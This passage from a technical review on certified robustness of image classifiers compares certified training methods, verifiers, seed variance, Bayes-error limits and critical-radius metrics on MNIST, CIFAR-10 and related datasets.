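Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracies as the state of the art for ReLU networks, but the improvements are small. On MNIST the gains are one image and three images out of 10,000, which a different random seed could easily reverse. On the other datasets they are 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has a higher certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, 40.39%.

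The closest competitor, CC-DIST, also learns from a robust teacher but matches the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same code and teacher, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. However, CC-DIST's published figure is 64.60%, so much of the gap may come from a set-up that suited CC-DIST badly. CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy in most comparisons.

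The teacher's robustness also seems to matter less than the method's name, adversarial distillation, suggests. At ε = 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with a normally trained one lowered certified accuracy by only about half a percentage point, to 35.37%, still higher than the 34.80% of CC-IBP, an expressive loss that uses no teacher.

On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean, attacked and certified accuracy all rose at first, but below a certain value of α, certified accuracy fell sharply while the other two kept rising. Finding the best α is slow because each candidate needs a full verification run. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training took about seven hours on part of one graphics processor, and verification took three days.

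### The cost in accuracy

At ε = 8/255, the AD-CERT student misclassifies 46% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 26% for its teacher. The student's accuracy on unperturbed images is about 9 percentage points below the teacher's at 2/255, and less than 1 point below on MNIST. Earlier methods lost more accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network had a clean error of 50.51% at 8/255, compared with 16.66% for a normally trained one. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, interval training at ε = 1/255 raised the clean error from 48.84% to 84.04% and gave a certified accuracy of 6.13%.

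Since 2018, accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more for small perturbations than for larger ones. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy has risen from 50% with Gowal and colleagues' method to 65% with AD-CERT, and clean accuracy from 70% to 79%. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen only from 32% to 36%, and clean accuracy from 49% to 54%.

Certified training does not always make a network more robust than adversarial training does, so a developer who accepts lower clean accuracy may not get greater robustness in exchange. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods, including Wong and Kolter's and interval training. Against AutoAttack, the best certified method's robust error was up to 15 percentage points higher than adversarial training's on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points higher on TinyImageNet. On MNIST, it was about 6 points higher in the ℓ2 norm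 but slightly lower in the ℓ∞ norm.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, and it may miss more of them on adversarially trained networks, which would make the comparison unfair. Another experiment by De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoids this problem, although they designed it to study how the shape of the perturbation set affects the gap. The attacker could move an input only along a few fixed, randomly chosen directions, so a search along each line finds the worst case almost exactly. They compared adversarial training with Wong and Kolter's method on CIFAR-10 and on an artificial task of distinguishing points on two concentric spheres. Networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method had a robust error up to 5 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 points higher on the spheres. The loss of robustness is real in these cases, although this attacker is much weaker than one who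 can move an input anywhere in a ball.

The comparison covers only methods that train on relaxations, without an attack loss. Mixed losses have narrowed the gap. The AD-CERT student's attacked accuracy is 2 to 5 points below its teacher's on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but this does not prove that the teacher is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student is certainly more robust than the teacher on the test images, because its certified accuracy of 93.98% exceeds the teacher's attacked accuracy of 93.83%.

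De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons cause the loss of robustness. Unstable neurons become more common as ε grows, and in their experiments the gap between the two kinds of training grew with ε too. On the spheres, the gap also grew when the two classes were closer together, which leaves less room for a loose bound.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, deal with unstable neurons without a certified loss. They start from an adversarially trained network and replace some of its unstable ReLUs with linear functions, which need no relaxation. They choose mainly neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, since these add most to the error in the next layer, and then continue adversarial training. They report that this raises certified robustness, but each replacement also removes some of the nonlinearity the network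 can use to tell classes apart.

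## How far certified robustness falls short of attack-tested robustness

Certified robustness falls short of attack-tested robustness in two ways. Within a single network, some images that withstand every attack tried still get no certificate. Across networks, the best certified accuracy reached at a given ε is far below the attack-tested accuracy of the best networks trained only to resist attacks. A better verifier can narrow the first gap, but closing the second also requires a different network.

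### Sorting the test images

At a given ε, every test image falls into one of four groups: images the network misclassifies even without perturbation, images for which an attack finds an adversarial example, images a verifier certifies as robust, and undecided images, for which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds. The share of undecided images equals the empirical robust accuracy minus the certified accuracy.

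For comparable figures, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main certified methods with the same code, the same seven-layer convolutional design and carefully tuned settings. Earlier papers had mostly quoted one another's results, even though their verifiers and time limits differed. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training:

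| Training | ε | Clean | Attack-tested | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 | about 72% |
| EDAC | 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0 | about 72% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 | about 36% |
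| EDAC | 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0 | about 42% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 0.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61% |

The PGD and EDAC networks were attacked with AutoAttack. For the others, Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the counterexample search of their branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, which is slightly stronger on such networks.

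At ε = 2/255, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies 21.18% of the original images, and attacks make it misclassify another 11.13%. The verifier certifies 64.41%, which leaves 3.28%, or 328 images, undecided after up to 1,000 seconds each. On the adversarially trained networks, nearly every image that survives the attack is undecided. The zeros in the table are rough estimates because they come from the first ten test images. Even if the verifier could certify 26% of all images, it would certify none of ten random images about 5% of the time.

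An undecided image may be robust but have a bound too loose to prove it, or it may have an adversarial example that no attack has found. Complete verification can determine which, and it often finishes on small networks. On Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, the exact solver certified most of the images that linear programs had left undecided. It found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.4% of the test images. But that network had only 200 hidden neurons, and attacks can be much less effective on networks with unusual components.

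RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested with AutoAttack, shows how much that test can overstate robustness. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lists the lowest accuracy measured under any later attack alongside the AutoAttack result. In April 2026 the two figures agreed for most entries, though for some this may only be because nobody had tried a stronger attack. One entry, MeanSparse, takes the leading network and adds an operator that suppresses small variations in its features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but 73.10% under attacks that replaced the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attacked with adversarial examples made for the network it was built on.

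One RobustBench entry, a network trained to be verifiable, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an attack-tested accuracy of 32.64%. At most 0.4% of the images therefore remain in doubt, but the network ranks 92nd out of 99 entries.

### The best certified network and the best attacked one

The leader in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network 94 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. Its attack-tested accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 73.71%, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 38.30 percentage points lower. Mao and colleagues' other networks make it possible to divide that difference into three parts:

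| Network and measure | Accuracy at 8/255 | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, attack-tested | 73.71% | – |
| Seven-layer EDAC network, attack-tested | 42.48% | 31.23 points |
| Seven-layer MTL-IBP network, attack-tested | 36.02% | 6.46 points |
| Seven-layer MTL-IBP network, certified | 35.41% | 0.61 points |

Only the last and smallest drop comes from images that the verifier left undecided. The middle drop is roughly the robustness that a network of this design loses when it is trained to be certifiable. The first drop is between two networks that were both trained against attacks, so it reflects the leader's size, its training data and improvements in adversarial training, not certified training. The leader's developers used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

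Other RobustBench entries show roughly how much network size alone contributes to attack-tested accuracy. In one group of networks from 2021, each trained with a million synthetic images, this accuracy was 56.66% for a ResNet-18, 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.58% for a WideResNet-106-16. Certified training cannot easily use larger networks to raise accuracy, because they are harder to verify.

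The 73.71% is an upper bound on the leader's true robust accuracy, so undiscovered adversarial examples may account for part of the first drop. Raising the certified accuracy with a perfect verifier would barely change the comparison, because the MTL-IBP network classifies only 54.28% of the original images correctly and no verifier could certify more than that. Other certified networks narrow the gap a little. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 35.84% and SortNet's is 40.39%, which is still 33 points below the leader's 73.71%.

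At ε = 2/255, the EDAC network's attack-tested accuracy is 8 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. Certified training accounts for 4.7 of these points and undecided images for the other 3.3. A larger attack-trained network would probably widen this gap too. The WideResNet should do at least as well at 2/255 as at 8/255, because every image that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one.

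### Matching the verifier to the training

The first gap also depends on which verifier someone uses, and the effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with intervals alone, then with CROWN using interval pre-activation bounds, and then with MN-BaB:

| Training | Intervals | CROWN with interval bounds | MN-BaB | Attack-tested |
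|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN with interval bounds | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

With interval bounds, the interval-trained network has by far the highest certified robustness and the MTL-IBP network has almost none. Branch and bound reverses the order. The MTL-IBP network has 6,707 images that withstand the attacks but that interval bounds cannot certify, and MN-BaB proved about 95% of them robust. Nearly all of the network's shortfall under interval bounds was therefore due to the verifier.

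Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, found the same kind of mismatch between linear and semidefinite programs. They compared two digit classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. One had been trained with a penalty derived from a semidefinite bound, the other with Wong and Kolter's method. At ε = 0.1, the results were:

| Verifier | Semidefinite-trained network | Wong and Kolter's network |
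|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 42% | 82% |
| Semidefinite program | 88% | 88% |
| Both in sequence | 88% | 88% |
| Withstood PGD | 90% | 88% |

The second network is no more robust than the first on these images, although the linear program rates it 40 points higher. The second network's certified and attack-tested accuracies are both 88%, so its true robust accuracy is exactly 88%, while the first network's lies between 88% and 90%. The sample was presumably small, since the semidefinite program is so slow, but sampling error can hardly explain a 40-point reversal on the same networks.

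Maleki, Adibi and colleagues propose running the verifiers in sequence, from fastest to slowest, as in the second-order cone experiments described earlier. The sequence certifies every image that any of the verifiers can certify. When the linear program certifies 82% of the images, the semidefinite program runs on the other 18%, and the average time falls from 329 minutes per image to 59. On the network where the linear program certifies only 42%, the average is 191 minutes. Starting the semidefinite stage with fewer constraints, and adding more only after a failure, reduces these averages to 42 and 134 minutes. Also leaving out constraints that barely improve the bound reduces them to 35 and 111 minutes.

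In the table, the sequence certifies no more images than the semidefinite program alone. In a harder test, however, it raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%, where attacks set an upper limit of 48%. The linear program alone certified 14%, which implies that the two verifiers certified none of the same images. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. The extra 14 points therefore compensate for an unreliable solver, and a better one might have certified those images without the linear program.

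The choice among strong verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At ε = 2/255, both certified 6,436 images, and only 15 images were certified by one but not the other. At 8/255, only 9 were. This suggests that switching between current tools will not certify many of the remaining undecided images. It does not show that those images are fragile, because the two verifiers work on similar principles.

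### How much depends on the random seed

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ because of the random seed, which sets their initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this affects certified accuracy. They trained ten copies of a four-layer residual network on MNIST, changing only the seed, and did the same on a NASA dataset for detecting frost in images of the Martian surface. They used ordinary cross-entropy loss and stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

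| Images | ε | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. In the most extreme case, the share of images certified differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

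This is partly because the curves fall so steeply. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.006 to 0.008 reduces the average share by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. Two networks whose certified radii differ by 0.001, roughly a seventh of the radius, could therefore differ by 30 points at ε = 0.007. Certified radius may vary much less from seed to seed than certified accuracy does.

Le and Cao also collected the largest improvement in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. These ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing because the spread across seeds in their own networks was larger. But those networks were not trained for robustness, and the comparison does not carry over to networks that were. Mao and colleagues ran each of their certified training methods with three seeds, and the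 standard deviation in certified accuracy was never above 0.7 points, so an 8-point improvement on such a network is far too large to be luck.

Small improvements are another matter. These are Mao and colleagues' averages over three seeds on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 55.32 ± 0.68% | 34.99 ± 0.28% |
| SABR | 63.62 ± 0.22% | 34.97 ± 0.62% |
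| MTL-IBP | 64.00 ± 0.37% | 35.23 ± 0.18% |

The newer methods are clearly better than interval training at 2/255, but the differences at 8/255 are within the noise. In published results, MTL-IBP led interval training by 0.47 points at 8/255, but better tuning of the interval method reduced that lead to 0.13.

Earlier papers also tended to report the best of three seeds. On average, the best of three is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 0.3 points to MTL-IBP's result at 2/255. AD-CERT's gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 are about the same size, so a single run cannot establish them.

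Choosing the best seed after verification does not reliably produce a more robust network. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so a seed that did well on one half did well on the other. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311.

### Do overlapping classes set a limit?

Some researchers suspect that the data themselves prevent much higher certified accuracy. If two classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to either, no classifier can always be right, and the lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness makes the problem worse, because the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in a ball around each image.

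Suppose an input is a single number, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches at 1 makes no errors, but at ε = 0.1 it is not robust for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which make up 10% of the data. Moving the threshold loses at least as many robust inputs in one class as it gains in the other, so 90% is the highest possible robust accuracy. If the classes were more than 0.2 apart, a threshold midway between them would give 100% robust accuracy.

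Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this idea to calculate upper limits on certified robust accuracy. They spread each class's probability over the perturbation ball, prove that this cannot reduce the Bayes error, and estimate how much of the data lies too close to a boundary. On an artificial dataset of two crescents, whose distribution is known exactly, the limit at ε = 0.15 is 85.72%, and a certifiably trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they calculate a limit of 67.49% for any classifier.

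The argument is sound where classes are this close together, but the CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful. Nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around each known image and adding up the bumps. Each image has 3,072 pixel values and each class has only 5,000 training images, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error of their two image datasets at 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the 32.5% loss on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from how many images are estimated to lie near class boundaries, which is the hardest part to check.

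The images show no such crowding. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues cite a measured separation of about 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm between training images of different classes, and balls of radius 8/255 overlap only when their centres are within 0.063. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This is evidence that some labels are uncertain, but it does not show that a change of 2/255 per pixel turns one class into another.

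Attack results also count against the 67.49% limit. The PGD-trained network in Mao and colleagues' comparison has an attack-tested accuracy of 72.41% at ε = 2/255, and the RobustBench leader has 73.71% at ε = 8/255. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they don't prove the limit wrong. But for it to hold, attacks on the RobustBench leader would have to miss adversarial examples for at least 6% of all test images, even at the larger radius. A certified accuracy above 67.49% would disprove the limit, but AD-CERT's is 65.08%, which is 2.4 points too low.

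Certified networks tend to fail on the same images. At ε = 8/255, none of Mao and colleagues' six certifiably trained networks could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with an expected 766 if their failures were independent. Ambiguous images could be one cause, but the networks also share a design and a training set, which could be another. Many of these images do not seem inherently fragile. At least one of the six networks was certified on 47.94% of the test images, while the RobustBench leader withstands attacks on 73.71%. So on at least 25% of all test images, the leader withstands attacks but none of the six could be certified.

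Even if correct, a limit of this kind would not explain either gap, because it restricts attack-trained networks as much as certified ones. It applies to a network's true robust accuracy, whether or not anyone can prove that accuracy.

The limit on robust accuracy would be higher if a network only had to keep its answer for most perturbations in the ball, because inputs near a boundary would reduce accuracy less. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that the minimum error under this weaker requirement is at least the minimum error for full robustness in a much smaller ball.

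## Robustness as a distance: critical radii and their distribution

Certified accuracy at a single ε does not show how narrowly each image passed or failed. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, an image that withstands every change up to 0.031 counts as a failure, and so does one that withstands only 0.001. Reporting each image's critical radius preserves this difference. It also removes the need to choose ε in advance, although comparing two networks still requires deciding how to summarise the radii.

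### Finding the radius by binary search

Binary search, the bisection mentioned earlier, turns a verifier's yes-or-no answers into a radius. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. On the small network, four tests starting from the range 0 to 1.6 give:

| Verifier | ε tested, and whether certified | Range left | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.8 no, 0.4 yes, 0.6 yes, 0.7 no | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.625 |
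| Triangle program | 0.8 yes, 1.2 no, 1.0 no, 0.9 no | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.833 |
| Exact | 0.8 yes, 1.2 yes, 1.4 no, 1.3 no | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.25 |

Only the exact verifier's search converges to the critical radius. The searches that use the other two verifiers treat "undecided" as a no, so each finds a radius that its own verifier can certify. A fast verifier may certify an input at one ε and fail at a slightly smaller one, because its choice of slopes can change abruptly as the pre-activation bounds change. The result is still sound, since a certificate for the larger ball covers the smaller one, but the search may miss the largest ε that the verifier could certify.

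An attack gives an upper bound on the critical radius. On the small network, the input (1.3, 0) has a margin of −0.1, so the critical radius is at most 1.3. The interval verifier gives a lower bound of 0.6, so the critical radius is between 0.6 and 1.3.

### How often and how badly a network fails

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues proposed two statistics based on critical radii in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a critical radius of at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average critical radius of those inputs, so a lower value means worse failures.

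Since exact radii took too long to compute, they searched for the nearest adversarial example only in the region around each input where no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear there, so they could search with a linear program, which took about 1.5 seconds per digit image. The distance it finds is an upper bound on the critical radius, because a closer adversarial example may lie outside the region. On the small network at (−0.5, 0), for instance, both ReLUs are off and the margin is 2.5 throughout the region, so the search would find no adversarial example, although the critical radius is 1.5.

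Even so, it found far more adversarial examples than L-BFGS, the older attack from Szegedy's group. Bastani and colleagues tested both on LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits, and on two copies that they had trained further on the adversarial examples from one of the two methods. They set ε to 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255:

| Network | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, linear program |
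|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Trained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The second network is the most robust when measured with L-BFGS, because it had learned to resist that attack. The stronger search shows that it is barely more robust than the original and less robust than the third network.

The third network's severity score fell from 12.4 to 11.7, but this does not necessarily mean the network became less robust, because the score averages critical radii only over images that count as failures. Suppose three such images have critical radii of 4, 12 and 20, for an average of 12. If training raises the last radius to 25, that image no longer counts as a failure, and the average falls to 8 although no image became less robust.

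### Estimating the radius from gradients

Attacks give only upper bounds on the critical radius, and in 2018 no verifier could give useful lower bounds for large image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound from how fast the margin can change.

Let m be the margin over one rival class at the original input. Let L be the margin's Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R, meaning the most it can change per unit of distance. Moving a distance d lowers the margin by at most Ld, so the rival cannot win within a distance of

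min(m/L, R).

The smallest such value over all rivals is a lower bound on the critical radius. L is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient in the ball. On the small network, the gradient is (−2, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) or (0, 0), depending on which ReLUs are on. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is 2 for the first three gradients, so L = 2 and the bound is 2.5/2 = 1.25. This equals the critical radius here, but on most networks the bound is too low because the margin does not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.

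With the true L, this would be a certificate, but CLEVER estimates L from gradients at random points in the ball. The largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the true maximum, so CLEVER records the largest from each of many samples and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This distribution has a finite upper end, which CLEVER takes as its estimate of L, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains. Weng and colleagues applied the score to large photograph classifiers and found that it agreed well with the size of adversarial examples from strong attacks.

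But if the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high and is no longer a lower bound. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how easily gradient masking can cause this. Gradient masking is any feature of a network that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without making the network harder to fool. Goodfellow's example rounds each input up to the nearest 1/255 before passing it to an ordinary network. The rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random point is almost always zero. CLEVER therefore estimates L as zero and returns R, however large R is. With this rounding step in front of the small network and R = 10, the score would be 10, although the critical radius is still about 1.25.

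The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory's assumptions and hardly changes the result. If the ramps took up a billionth of each step, a random image of 784 pixels would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having any pixel on a ramp. Gradient masking can also happen by accident, for example when a sigmoid is so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning in such cases, so a user cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

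In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded by replacing the masking operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the staircase, the approximation could be the identity function. They tested the method on a 121-layer network. It works when the user knows which operation hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had already accepted it as a possible remedy in that case. It does not help detect masking that nobody has noticed.

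### Measuring the radii of many images

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) defines a robustness distribution as the critical radii of a set of images. The researchers used complete verifiers, so their lower bounds on these radii do not depend on gradients. Their first experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any the network misclassified.

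They tested 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and recorded the largest one they could prove safe. Each test had a one-hour limit. Ordinary binary search should need at most eight tests for 200 values, but it took 12.7 tests on average because some ran out of time or memory.

Bosman and colleagues reduced the waiting by running two tests at once, at different values of ε. If the larger ε is safe, or the smaller one has an adversarial example, the search cancels the other test because its result is already implied. This cut the average time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9 but used about 25% more processor time. Running eight tests at once cut the average to 1.2 hours but used nearly three times as much processor time as running one.

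The search left a gap for only 61 of the 2,301 pairs of network and image, where a timeout or other error occurred between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε with an adversarial example. For those pairs, the recorded value is a lower bound on the critical radius.

### Do the radii follow a log-normal distribution?

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Most radii are then fairly small, with a long tail of larger ones. Bosman and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curves of the data and the log-normal, and rejects the fit if that distance is too large to be explained by chance. If the pattern held generally, a small sample of images would be enough to estimate the whole distribution.

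The evidence for a general pattern is weak. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 images on five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They blame the test, which they think is too strict for large samples of values on a grid. Another explanation is that the log-normal is only an approximation and that 100 images are too few to reveal the difference.

The log-normal fit also fails on many other networks. For radii measured on test images, the test rejected the fit for seven of the eight MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues class as adversarially trained, and for both convolutional MNIST networks with ordinary training. It rejected the fit for only two of nine adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. But the CIFAR-10 samples contained 17 to 25 radii, and with so few the test is unlikely to detect a poor fit. The test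 could not be run for three more GTSRB networks, because some recorded radii were zero and a log-normal variable is always positive.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 original networks. However, the average radius was lower on test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. These results are not independent, since every network was tested on the same images, but a small difference could easily go undetected in samples of 100. A separate study tested three of the networks on about 1,000 images of each kind and found a significant difference for one.

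### When the verifier runs out of time

On harder networks, the measured distribution depends heavily on the verifier. For these, Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, again with one hour per test. The fully connected MNIST networks were the exception and kept the earlier verifier. The table gives the share of test images with a timeout or error near the boundary, the share for which no test gave an answer, and the average gap between the largest safe ε and the smallest ε with an adversarial example:

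| Network | Training | Error near the boundary | No answer at all | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Normal | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Normal | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | Normal | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
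| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Normal | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |

The PGD-trained GTSRB network had an average proven radius of 0.015. Adding the gap gives an average upper limit of 0.044, nearly three times as high. For the normally trained version, the two figures were 0.007 and 0.017. The ranges overlap slightly, so these averages alone do not prove that adversarial training increased the critical radii, although it probably did.

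Images for which verification gives no answer at all drop out of the distribution. The remaining images are the easiest to verify and may not be typical. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis for this reason.

### Two networks whose ranking reverses

Even with exact radii, we cannot always tell which of two networks is more robust. Suppose each input is a single number x, with 60% of inputs in class A at x = −1 and 40% in class B at x = 1. Both networks give class A a score of 0. Network P gives class B a score of x, and network Q gives it x − 0.6. P therefore switches class at x = 0 and Q at x = 0.6, so both classify every input correctly.

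Every input has a critical radius of 1 on network P. On network Q, the radius is 1.6 for class A and 0.4 for class B:

| Measure | Network P | Network Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 60% | P |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1.2 | 0% | 60% | Q |
| Mean radius | 1.00 | 1.12 | Q |
| Median radius | 1.0 | 1.6 | Q |
| 5% quantile of the radii | 1.0 | 0.4 | P |

Both networks are linear, so interval bounds are exact and loose verification cannot explain the reversal. Network Q is more robust on the larger class but less robust on the smaller one, so it scores better on some measures and worse on others.

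Bosman and colleagues found a similar reversal between two of their MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and the other with three layers of 1,024. At ε = 0.012, the smaller network was robust on all of the training images it classified correctly, and the larger on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the smaller was robust on 49% and the larger on 66%. On about 1,000 images, the smaller network's lead at ε = 0.012 was only 94.8% to 93.9%, which could be chance, but the larger network's lead at ε = 0.04 was wider, at 71.9% to 40.4%.

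Those larger samples come from *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024), which also separated the radii by digit. The study used up to 100 training and 100 test images of each digit on three networks. Within each network, most pairs of digits had significantly different distributions. One network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit, as with classes A and B above.

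They also measured how far an image of a 9 had to change before the network classified it as each of the other digits, and these distances differed as well. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, misreading a 130 km/h sign on a motorway as a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading it as 120 km/h.

### What a single number leaves out

The mean radius is sensitive to inputs that are already easy. On network Q, raising the switching point by another 0.1 increases the radius by 0.1 for 60% of the inputs and reduces it by 0.1 for the other 40%, so the mean rises. If the switching point moves to 9, the network misclassifies all of class B, and class A's radius becomes 10. The mean is then 6, even if misclassified inputs are given a radius of zero.

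*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a different kind of certificate, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The certified ℓ2 radius grows with that answer's share of the copies. The paper shows that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any mean certified radius if the verifier uses enough copies.

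The number of noisy copies can also change how classifiers rank. In the paper's example, the data have two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The constant classifier's mean radius is higher with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

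Sun and colleagues argue that this measure has influenced how researchers train smoothed classifiers. Of the 13 papers they surveyed, seven claimed the best results to date based on the mean radius, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius. Compared with simple training on noisy images, the newer methods did better on easy images and worse on hard ones. The dependence on the number of copies is specific to smoothing, but the mean can favour easy inputs even when every radius is exact, as networks P and Q show.

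Leaving out misclassified images can also distort the mean. Bosman and colleagues trained two versions of the network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, one against the PGD attack and one against the single-step FGSM attack. The PGD-trained version classified 77 of the first 100 test images correctly, and its mean radius on those 77 was 0.290. The FGSM-trained version classified all 100 correctly, and its mean radius was 0.223. If misclassified images count as zero, both means are 0.223.

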